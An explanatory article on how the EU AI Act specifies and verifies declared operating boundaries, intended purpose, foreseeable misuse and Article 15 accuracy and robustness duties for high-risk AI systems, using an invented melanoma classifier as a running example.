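# Declared operating boundaries for high-risk AI systems: how robustness requirements are specified and verified

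## What is a declared operating boundary?

A declared operating boundary is everything the maker of an AI system states about the conditions in which the system performs as promised. It covers the people or objects the system is for, the equipment that supplies its data, the setting in which people use it, and the level of performance to expect there. European law has no single term for this. The statements appear in instructions for use, sales material and technical files, and the European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to write them and support them with evidence.

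As an invented example, a company sells a melanoma classifier, software that examines close-up photographs of skin lesions and flags those likely to be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The company states that the software is for adult patients in specialist clinics, and for images from two named models of dermatoscope camera (a dermatoscope is a lighted magnifier that a doctor holds against the skin). It tested the software on lesions of which 20% were melanoma, and reports that the software flagged 90% of the melanomas (its sensitivity) and correctly left alone 90% of the harmless lesions (its specificity). Among 1,000 lesions like those in the test, 200 would be melanomas, of which the software would catch 180 and miss 20. It would also flag 80 of the 800 harmless lesions.

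A clinic considering the software will want to know which patients, cameras and settings those figures hold for. The clinic may treat teenagers or use a third model of camera. It may also see patients directly, without a family doctor first picking out the suspicious lesions, in which case melanoma would be much rarer than one lesion in five. The clinic can't tell from the two percentages alone whether they apply in these cases, but it can see from the boundary where the company's evidence stops. The third camera might work as well as the other two, or badly, and the company has made no claim about it.

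### Why a learned system needs one

Much medical equipment follows rules that an engineer wrote down. If an infusion pump sounds an alarm above a set pressure, the engineer can read the rule and work out what the pump will do at a pressure nobody has tested. The melanoma classifier contains no such rule. Its developers fed it thousands of images with known diagnoses and adjusted its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers matched the diagnoses well enough. Those parameters determine how it classifies a new image, but nobody can tell by reading them how it will classify a picture from an unfamiliar camera. The European Commission, in its overview *AI Act*, says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a particular decision, and gives this as one reason for having rules.

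The company therefore has to rely on tests. The images a developer holds back for this purpose are called "testing data" in *Article 3* of the Act (European Commission online edition). They are used to confirm the system's expected performance, independently of its training, before it goes on sale. Such a test is a sample, which supports conclusions about the population it came from. Even an excellent poll of French voters may reveal little about an election in Germany.

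In symbols, let P be the joint distribution of patients, lesions, cameras and diagnoses from which the test images came, and let Q be the clinic's own distribution. The declared sensitivity estimates the probability, under P, that the software flags a lesion given that the lesion is a melanoma. If Q matches P, the estimate also applies to the clinic, within sampling error. Otherwise, the test result by itself sets no lower bound on the sensitivity at the clinic, and somebody has to supply a further argument or test to establish one.

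Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. A routine equipment purchase can cause it. Suppose the clinic replaces one of its two cameras with a newer model. The patients and their melanomas are the same, but the new camera sharpens edges and lights the skin more warmly, which makes brown lesions look redder. If the classifier learned to rely on the shades of brown the old cameras produced, it may now miss melanomas it would have caught a week earlier. It may also work just as well as before. The doctor sees the same kind of answer on the screen in either case, so the clinic needs to know beforehand that the new camera is outside the stated conditions.

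Regulators treat this as a safety matter. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists drifting performance and wrong outputs among its examples of failure or malfunction, and gives input data in an unforeseen format as one example of an outside cause.

A boundary written in words is always a rough approximation of P. The company's boundary, "adult patients in specialist clinics", includes both a clinic in Seville and one in Tampere, whose patients differ in skin tone, age and sun exposure, and whose staff may hold the camera differently. The test images may not have represented both clinics, and much of the engineering work on operating boundaries consists of making the written boundary and the data agree.

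### The AI Act as product-safety law

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI into four levels of risk, from practices it bans to uses it does not regulate. Operating boundaries matter most for high-risk AI systems, the level just below the banned practices.

In form, the Act is product-safety law. It borrows from the New Legislative Framework, a template the EU already uses for toys, lifts and pressure equipment. Legislators set out in general terms what a product must achieve, technical standards supply the detail, and the manufacturer shows before sale that the product complies. Unlike a law on lifts, the Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. It also covers hazards that older product laws were not written to address. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital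 Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and mentions unpredictable model behaviour and poor robustness or accuracy among the risks inherent to AI systems.

Most duties under the Act fall on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority. Here the software company is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. Neither can judge alone whether the classifier is fit for a given patient, because the company knows what was in its test set while the clinic knows which patients it sees. The company therefore has to convey what it knows through the declared boundary, so that the clinic can compare that information with its own circumstances.

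The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. One is to fall under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and rating people's credit. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

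The other route to high-risk status is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), applies the same two conditions to medical AI. The melanoma classifier is high-risk because diagnostic software is a medical device, the Medical Devices Regulation is on the Annex I list, and the device rules require third-party assessment for most diagnostic software.

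An AI component can count as a safety component because of what would happen if it failed, even if its purpose is not safety. The Commission's draft guidelines describe an AI system that tunes a household gas appliance to burn fuel efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the system is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. An AI system that only plans heating times around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would leave people with a cold room or a larger bill. The 2026 amendment wrote this distinction into Article 6.

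On either route, classification begins with the intended purpose, roughly the use that the provider describes in its own documents. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* lists it before both annexes in its checklist. The provider's description therefore has two legal effects. It sets out where the declared performance should hold, and it helps determine whether the strict rules apply at all. If a company sold the same image software for tidying a photo archive, the intended purpose would be different, and the system might fall outside the high-risk class.

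High-risk systems must meet requirements in areas such as data, documentation and human oversight, and Article 15 sets requirements for accuracy and robustness. The wording has to be broad because the same law covers both credit scoring and skin cancer detection. Article 15 does not set a minimum sensitivity for a melanoma classifier or limit how far that sensitivity may fall when the camera changes.

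Harmonised standards should fill much of that gap. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, a provider who follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may choose another method, but must then show that the system meets those requirements without the presumption.

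Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries it out itself. For the melanoma classifier, the amended Article 43 adds the AI Act's requirements to the assessment that medical-device law already prescribes, so the company goes through one procedure for both laws. The assessment takes place before sale and relies on the evidence available then. If the clinic buys its new camera three years later, the original assessment does not cover that camera unless the provider included it.

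### Cars, aircraft and machinery

Some of the best-known work on operating boundaries comes from automated driving and aviation, but Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to either because the relevant laws are listed in Section B of Annex I. That section covers sectors with their own approval systems, including motor vehicles, railways, marine equipment and, for unmanned aircraft, civil aviation. The Act's requirements do apply to high-risk systems under the laws in Section A, which are built on the New Legislative Framework and include the Medical Devices Regulation.

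Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in Section B products from nearly all of the Act. In the version reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the only provisions that still apply are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing, a group of final provisions, and some rules on supervised trials that depend on what the sector law contains. The Act also amends the sector laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed rules under them, which leaves it more latitude than direct application would. The 2026 amendment extended that duty to further parts of the aviation regulation. The European Parliament and Council expect the Section B laws to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". Until then, vehicle law determines what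 a carmaker must declare about an automated driving system.

The 2026 amendment removed the old Machinery Directive from Section A and added its successor, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, to Section B (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*). Before the change, a maker of factory robots with AI safety components had to follow both the AI Act and the machinery rules. Legislators gave the Commission less discretion over machinery than over aviation. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's own requirements and apply by 2 August 2028.

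Medical devices stayed in Section A, but in December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the device laws that would move them to Section B too. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, explains that the high-risk requirements would then bind device makers only where a further Commission act made them applicable. The proposal is still before the legislators, and the Council of the EU (2026) reported that Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027. Even if devices stay in Section A, the amended Act requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit particular requirements, including Article 15, because a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. The melanoma classifier's position under Article 15 is therefore clear under current law but could change before the requirement takes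 effect.

### When the requirements apply

As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk requirements are not yet in force. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The maker of the melanoma classifier therefore has until August 2028 to comply, and a company selling software that sorts job applications has until December 2027.

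The legislators' explanation is that standards, common specifications and guidance were not ready, and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Cooley, a law firm, says companies on the old timetable would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. This is a serious difficulty for robustness, because a provider can hardly show that its classifier is robust enough when nobody has settled how to measure that.

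Older systems get even more time. If the company lawfully sells the first unit of its classifier before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if their design hasn't changed. A private clinic could therefore be using a melanoma classifier well into the 2030s whose stated limits are based only on medical-device law, not the AI Act.

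## What must a provider declare about purpose and limits?

Providers declare their operating boundaries in separate parts, because different provisions of the AI Act cover the system's purpose, the risks the provider has considered, the data it used, what customers need to know and what authorities may inspect. The intended purpose comes first because most of the rest depends on it.

### Purpose and misuse

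Article 3(12), which the European Commission quotes in its draft classification guidelines, defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". "Detects melanoma" would therefore be an incomplete purpose for the classifier. The company also has to specify who operates it, on which patients, with which cameras and at what point in the diagnosis. The definition draws on what the provider specifies in the instructions for use, in sales materials and statements, and in the technical documentation, so marketing claims also help set the boundary.

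Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, an annotated copy of the Act's text, includes the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse from Article 3(13), which covers use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Such misuse does not require bad faith. If the company declared the classifier for adults, a dermatologist who runs it on a 16-year-old is misusing it in this sense. So is a clinic whose archive software compresses each photograph before the classifier receives it. Using the classifier on leaf spots probably falls outside the definition, because no reasonable provider would expect that.

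### What the provider writes, and for whom

Article 9 requires the provider to run and document a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. According to activeMind.legal, the provider first identifies and analyses the risks of using the AI system as intended. It then estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It also adds any risks discovered once the AI system is on the market and adopts measures against the risks it identified for intended use.

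The main readers of the resulting risk file are the provider's engineers and whoever assesses conformity. Article 9 requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. It does not prescribe how many scenarios the file must contain. An entry for the classifier might record that clinics replace cameras every few years, that sensitivity with unlisted camera models is unknown, and that the software therefore reads the camera model from the image file and rejects images from unlisted models.

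Under Article 10(4), the data sets must take into account, as far as the intended purpose requires, what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. For the classifier, geography affects skin tone and sun exposure. The context is a specialist clinic that sees lesions family doctors have already picked out as suspicious. Behaviour includes how nurses hold the camera and which lesions they choose to photograph. The function is to advise a dermatologist who will also examine the patient.

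The company doesn't write a separate document for Article 10(4), but it must be able to show that its data match its declaration. Under Article 42(1), authorities presume that the company complies with Article 10(4) if it trained and tested the system on data reflecting the declared setting. A company that declares its product for every specialist clinic in the EU will need much more varied images to qualify for that presumption than one that names three countries.

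The instructions for use are the part of the boundary that the clinic sees. They must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and understandable to deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which lists their required contents. The provider must state the system's intended purpose and the tested levels of accuracy and robustness that users can expect, with the accuracy metrics and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels. It must also describe circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, in intended use or under foreseeable misuse. The instructions also cover human oversight, hardware, maintenance, expected lifetime and any changes the provider had already planned at the conformity assessment.

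Two items that matter a great deal to a boundary are required only "when appropriate": the system's performance for particular groups of people it is intended to be used on, and specifications for the input data. A list of approved cameras, for example, is an input specification. A provider could hardly call that list inappropriate if its software's answers may change with the camera, but the provider makes that judgement first, and an assessor or authority has to notice if it is wrong.

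Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation, which is for national authorities and for notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess products such as medical devices. The documentation includes the instructions for use but must give more detail. In it, the provider describes its design choices, its assumptions about the people on whom deployers will use the system, where the data came from, and how it tested the system, with dated and signed test reports. The provider also gives the accuracy for particular groups as well as overall, and lists foreseeable unintended outcomes. If only 3% of the test images showed patients over 80, for example, an assessor should be able to learn that from the file. The clinic doesn't normally receive the file, so a limit that appears only there can't influence how doctors use the software.

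The 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps", the next size up, supply the Annex IV elements in a simplified manner. The Commission must produce a form for this, and notified bodies must accept it. The documentation must still demonstrate compliance, so a firm that uses the form can describe its tests more briefly but still has to run them.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 requirements, and four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified each one. Most called for a process or a document, and only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete data. But some requirements that count as paperwork in such a classification still require testing, because a company that has to state its classifier's sensitivity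 must first measure it.

### When the documents disagree

A provider's documents may contradict one another. The instructions may restrict the classifier to adults in specialist clinics while the website shows a family doctor using it on a child. The European Commission addressed such conflicts in draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026.

The European Commission writes that providers should describe the envisaged use with "no ambiguity" about its scope and state any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses. The Commission would also look at contracts, terms of service and usage policies, although Article 3(12) doesn't name any of them.

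The strictest passage covers systems with many purposes, including general-purpose AI. If the provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against the provider and warns that it "may set a high bar". The melanoma classifier has a single purpose, so the passage doesn't apply to it directly. But the Commission notes that the intended purpose also matters for judging compliance with the high-risk requirements, and it would be odd to interpret the term differently there than when deciding whether a system is high-risk. If so, the photograph of the child is evidence that the company intends the software for children, and an assessor could ask for test results on children.

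In the part of the draft on Annex III uses, the European Commission rejects the argument, sometimes made by providers, that a system isn't high-risk if it only assists the person making the decision. Software that ranks job applicants has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter reviews the ranking. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't cite oversight as proof that its system isn't one. Human involvement can still help to show that a system qualifies for an exemption, for instance because it only does preparatory work or improves something a person has already finished. The classifier is high-risk through medical-device law, so this passage doesn't decide its class. But the same reasoning applies to a line such as "the dermatologist makes the final decision", which states a condition of use and doesn't relieve the company of having to show how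 well the software finds melanomas.

The draft also covers attempts to avoid the rules by splitting a product into modules that look harmless on their own. The Commission would assess the combined modules as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The provider has to decide the intended use before the system goes on sale, whether or not anyone later uses it that way.

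The Commission's guidelines are still a draft. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation by a month from its original deadline of 23 June 2026 and plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No adopted version had appeared by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies are likely to follow it anyway, because the draft is probably an early indication of how the Commission will approach supervision, as the law firm Arthur Cox suggests in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*.

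### Who answers for use outside the boundary?

Once the classifier is in the clinic, Article 26 also binds the clinic to the declaration. *Article 26*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. Under paragraph 4, if the clinic controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The clinic chooses and maintains its cameras, so this duty covers the new camera.

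The clinic must monitor the system as the instructions describe, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities, as the European Commission's *Article 26* summary explains. It must stop using the classifier if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. According to *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, the provider builds the tools for human oversight and the deployer assigns competent people to use them.

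The wording of a limit affects who is at fault. If the instructions say "Do not use on patients under 18", a clinic that uses the software to examine a 16-year-old breaches Article 26. If they say only "We tested the software on adults", the clinic has not clearly disobeyed anything, because that sentence is information rather than an instruction. Even with an explicit instruction, the provider has failed in its own duties under Articles 9 and 13 if it knew that clinics treat teenagers and never evaluated the risk or mentioned it in the instructions. Either party could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Liability law separately determines whether an injured patient receives compensation.

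Article 25 can make someone else the provider, with all of a provider's duties. According to the European Commission, this happens when someone puts their own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a firm that bought image software for tidying photo archives and offered it to hospitals for spotting melanoma would become a provider by changing the software's purpose.

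The clinic that examines teenagers is a harder case because its classifier is already high-risk, so the trigger for a changed purpose doesn't apply. The remaining possible trigger is substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as an unplanned change to the system that affects its compliance or modifies the purpose for which it was assessed. Retraining the software on teenagers' lesions would very likely qualify. Running unaltered software on a new group of patients changes the clinic's practice, but it is probably not a change "to an AI system". The more natural reading is that the clinic has broken Article 26 and remains a deployer. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

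Someone who becomes the new provider of a system needs to know its original operating boundary. Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council in 2026, obliges the original provider to pass on technical documentation and information about "known limitations and failure modes", and to allow access for testing where relevant. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A supplier of ordinary image software therefore has good reason to add a sentence saying so to its documents, because it can then keep what it knows about the software's weak spots to itself.

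### The incentive to declare little

The provider must produce evidence for each condition inside the boundary. To include teenagers, the company has to collect images of teenage melanomas, which are rare, and show that the software finds them. If it excludes teenagers, it avoids this expense, and much of the responsibility for any teenage patient passes to the clinic. Defensive narrowing means setting the boundary narrower than the use the provider expects, to avoid producing evidence or taking blame.

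Let R be the revenue from clinics that would use the software on teenagers, s the share of those clinics that would buy it even if the instructions excluded teenagers, and E the cost of the extra evidence and legal risk that come with declaring it for them. Declaring the software for teenagers then adds only (1 − s)R in revenue, so the company does better by excluding them whenever (1 − s)R is less than E.

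Suppose R is €500,000 and E is €200,000. If every clinic would respect the exclusion, s is 0, and including teenagers earns the company a net €300,000. If 80% of them would buy the system anyway, s is 0.8, and including teenagers brings in only €100,000, for a net loss of €100,000. The provider is therefore most tempted to exclude a use when it expects customers to ignore the exclusion. Misuse is also easiest to foresee in those cases, so the rule on foreseeable misuse at least applies where the temptation is strongest.

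The rule has some force because the definition depends on how people behave, which a provider can't change with a disclaimer. When the company excludes teenagers, their use becomes foreseeable misuse instead of part of the intended purpose. Article 9 still requires the company to evaluate the risk, and Article 13 still requires a warning. Article 14 requires human oversight to aim to reduce risks under foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, goes further and reads the Act as requiring providers to anticipate such misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art.

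The case against the rule starts from the wording of Article 9, which requires the provider to evaluate risks from misuse. But the step on adopting measures, in activeMind.legal's text, refers only to risks identified for intended use. Under a literal reading, a provider could record that clinics will probably use the classifier on teenagers, estimate the harm, and do nothing more than warn the clinics. Recital 65 of the Act partly supports this reading. It states that measures against foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training" of the system, although the legislators encourage providers to consider it.

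The literal reading is probably too lenient on providers. The same recital refers to "identifying and implementing risk mitigation measures for foreseeable misuse", which makes little sense if the Act requires no such measures. The literal reading would also be hard to reconcile with Article 14. But recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties of their own, and no court has ruled on the question.

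Even on the stricter reading, the provider doesn't have to find out how well its system works outside the boundary. Article 10(4) ties the data to the intended setting, and the accuracy figures in the instructions relate to the conditions the provider tested. A company could meet its duties on teenagers with a warning and an age field that blocks anyone under 18. These measures are useful because a blocked scan can't give false reassurance, but they produce no evidence about teenagers, and a clinic can't use the tool for a 16-year-old patient.

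The same problem is more serious with skin colour. Suppose the company has few images of melanoma on dark skin and declares that the classifier is for light skin only. A provider must report performance by group only for people on whom it intends the system to be used, so the company would not have to report how the classifier performs on dark skin. An authority might object that the product discriminates, but the foreseeable-misuse rule alone would not produce the missing images.

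Some narrow declarations are honest. A company that has tested its software only on adults should say so, and a regulator that punished it for that would encourage vaguer and broader claims. Regulators can test an exclusion by checking whether the rest of the company's conduct matches it. If sales staff visit children's hospitals and the software accepts a 12-year-old patient without a warning, the company intends that use whatever the manual says, and the Commission's draft gives authorities grounds to judge the company by that evidence. Together, the foreseeable-misuse rule and the broad reading of intended purpose work fairly well against sham exclusions, but they do little about a provider that sincerely excludes a group because evidence would be expensive.

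### A declaration for the melanoma classifier

The company could fit the core of its declaration on one page of the instructions for use. The example below, including its figures, is invented and omits contact details, cybersecurity and hardware. The right-hand column gives the point of Article 13(3) that each entry mainly addresses.

| Subject | Declaration | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The software labels a close-up photograph of one skin lesion "likely melanoma" or "melanoma not likely". A dermatologist considers the label, together with a full examination, when deciding whether to remove the lesion. | (b)(i) |
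| Patients and setting | Patients aged 18 or over, in specialist dermatology clinics, whom a family doctor has referred because of a suspicious lesion. | (b)(i) |
| Images | Unedited files from camera model A or camera model B, showing the whole lesion. The software rejects files from other models and images with a focus score below 70 out of 100. | (b)(vi) |
| Expected performance | We tested 1,000 lesions that met these conditions, 200 of them melanomas according to laboratory examination. The software flagged 180 melanomas (sensitivity 90%) and left 720 of 800 harmless lesions unflagged (specificity 90%). We expect at least 85% for both in any clinic that meets these conditions. | (b)(ii) |
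| Particular groups | The test included only 12 melanomas on dark brown or black skin. We can't give a reliable separate figure for these patients. | (b)(v) |
| Known weaknesses | Dense hair or tattoo ink across the lesion lowers sensitivity. Shave the area if possible, and disregard the label if ink covers the lesion. | (b)(ii) |
| Foreseeable misuse | Do not use the software on patients under 18, with other cameras, or to screen people without a suspicious lesion. Do not skip an examination because the label says "melanoma not likely". Each of these could lead a doctor to miss a melanoma. | (b)(iii) |
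| Oversight | A dermatologist examines every lesion, whatever the label. | (d) |
| Validity | These statements hold for software version 2.1. Contact us before you update the camera's firmware. | (e) |

The entry on particular groups gives the clinic information that the overall 90% figure does not show. It also keeps patients with dark skin inside the boundary, so the company remains responsible for finding out more. A sales manager might want to remove the entry because it is uncomfortable for the company.

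The page would become too vague to test if the company replaced the entry on images with "good-quality images from standard dermatoscopes". An independent tester would then have to decide which images are good enough, and the verdict may depend on that decision. Suppose the software catches 160 of 200 melanomas in a new trial, a sensitivity of 80%, which is below the declared minimum. The company reviews the 40 misses and excludes 25 of them for poor photo quality. Sensitivity rises to 160 out of 175, or about 91%, and the product passes. If the page had specified a focus score and a list of cameras, the company would have had to exclude those photographs before anyone knew the results.

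The other edit would change the performance entry to "high sensitivity in normal clinical practice; results may vary". Even if the conditions were precise, this statement would be untestable because no result could contradict it. If the system flagged only 140 of a clinic's 200 melanomas, the clinic could use the original entry to show that the measured sensitivity of 70% was below the promised minimum of 85%. With the edited entry, it would have no promised figure to compare with its result, and the company would have warned that results may vary.

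## What does the law require for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity?

The maker of the melanoma classifier promises a sensitivity of at least 85%. Whether that is good enough depends on Article 15 of the AI Act, which also governs how well the software must cope with faults and attacks. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it acknowledged that companies have their own reasons to sell software that works. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) quotes the Commission's reason for regulating anyway: "substandard operators need to improve their procedures".

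The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Article 15, which has five paragraphs. Some papers number them differently. For example, *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) cites the duty to be resilient as paragraph 3, but it is paragraph 4 in the official text. The error may come from an earlier draft of the Act, quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), which put that duty in paragraph 3. The table follows the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

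| Paragraph | Duty | Wording that sets its strength | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep them up | "appropriate level"; "consistently" | How high the level must be, and how much it may vary |
| 2 | The Commission encourages benchmarks and measurement methods | "as appropriate" | Which benchmarks, and when |
| 3 | Declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use | No qualifier | Which metrics are relevant |
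| 4 | Withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies | "as resilient as possible" | What is possible |
| 4 | Control feedback loops in systems that keep learning | "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" | Which systems still count as learning |
| 5 | Withstand attacks | "resilient", by solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | Which attackers to expect |
| 5 | Take measures against attacks specific to AI | "where appropriate" | Which of the named attacks matter |

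### What is an appropriate level?

Article 15 sets no figures, so each provider has to determine its own. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist that restates Article 15 as questions for providers, including which numerical threshold corresponds to the appropriate level of robustness.

The European Commission's *Recital 74* page gives two reference points, the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 8(1) makes both binding. If several competing products reached 93% sensitivity on similar patients, the company would struggle to defend 85% for software that helps decide whether to remove a lesion. It might defend 85% for software that only ranks appointments by urgency. To set a particular threshold, a provider has to consider measurement as well as law.

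Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology (measurement) authorities. This duty falls on the Commission alone, so a provider can't postpone its own testing because no official benchmark exists. The amended Article 96 also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, but the Commission's May 2026 draft covers only classification.

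Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy but does not mention robustness. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to cover robustness. The declaration should be clear and free of "misleading statements", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page. A provider can mislead through its choice of metric, even when every figure is true. Researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on disturbed data. Nolte and colleagues point out that a model may therefore look more robust under one metric than another.

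Suppose the company tests the classifier on 1,000 lesions in normal light and then in unusually warm light. In normal light it repeats its declared results, catching 180 melanomas and leaving 720 harmless lesions unflagged. In warm light it catches only 160 melanomas but leaves 740 harmless lesions unflagged. It gives 900 correct answers both times, so the overall share of correct answers shows no loss of robustness, although the classifier now misses 40 melanomas instead of 20. Paragraph 3 refers to the "relevant" accuracy metrics, and the overall share is hardly relevant to software for finding melanoma, because it doesn't reflect the increase in missed melanomas.

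### Consistent performance throughout the lifecycle

Paragraph 1 also requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither term. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a system could count as consistent if a measure such as accuracy varies little from its average over time. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object that such a test has the same weaknesses as the measure it uses.

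Variance alone can't be the right test, because software that missed half of all melanomas every month would show no variance. Results from small samples also vary by chance. At a true sensitivity of 90%, the standard error for n melanomas is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). For a clinic that sees 20 melanomas a quarter, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so a result of 80% in spring and 95% in summer is unremarkable. For a group of clinics that sees 200 a quarter, it is 2.1 points, and a drop from 90% to 80% would almost certainly be real.

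A better reading starts from the words "in those respects", which refer back to the appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. On this reading, a system's performance may vary and still be consistent, as long as it stays at or above the levels that justified selling the system, apart from fluctuations that chance can explain.

Article 12 uses "lifetime" instead of "lifecycle", and Nolte and colleagues consider whether the two words differ. A lifecycle might run from the first design until the last customer stops using the system, while a lifetime might cover only the years in use. But a half-built classifier can't be expected to reach 85% sensitivity, and Article 2(8) exempts testing and development before sale, except for testing under real-world conditions. The most workable reading is that the provider must meet the levels during use and plan for this during design.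 The company would have to consider, for instance, how its two listed cameras age.

The duty covers only the system's intended purpose, so a drop in sensitivity with an unlisted camera isn't necessarily inconsistent performance in the legal sense.

### Errors, faults and inconsistencies

Paragraph 4 covers problems inside the system and in its environment, particularly those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. For example, a nurse may photograph the wrong mole, a dropped connection may leave an image half transmitted, or two cameras may record the same colour differently.

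The Act does not define robustness. According to Tamponi and colleagues, a technical report on neural networks describes it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no provider could demonstrate. They propose that providers specify "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For example, a provider could state that sensitivity (of what) falls by no more than three points when the colour temperature of the lighting varies within a given range (to what).

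Recital 75 adds "unexpected situations" to the list of problems. Its example of a technical solution is a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when anomalies occur or the system operates outside predetermined limits (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 75*). This is the closest the Act comes to describing an operating boundary as an engineer would. The classifier's refusal of images from unlisted cameras is one such mechanism.

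Article 15(4) sets a broad duty of robustness and adds that providers "may" use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve it. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this is too narrow for AI agents, systems that carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision, because an agent can pursue its goal in a harmful way without any component breaking down. That objection applies to the optional plans but not to the general duty, which is much broader. Gardhouse and colleagues also object that accuracy presupposes a correct answer, and this problem is harder to resolve for agents. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, and often no single allocation is correct.

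### How strict is "as resilient as possible"?

Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which sounds stricter. Nolte and colleagues treat paragraph 4 as the more specific rule and conclude that the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible. Since systems need only be "resilient" against attacks, they also infer that the robustness duty is stricter than the cybersecurity duty. They attribute this difference to providers having more control over errors and faults than over attackers.

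The comparison with cybersecurity is doubtful. The cybersecurity duty is unqualified ("shall be resilient"), whereas systems need only be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which implies that some failures are unavoidable. The earlier draft used the unqualified wording for errors and faults too, so legislators probably added "as possible" to soften the duty. The provider also doesn't control most accidents, such as a nurse smearing gel on a lens, but it can decide who has access to its training data.

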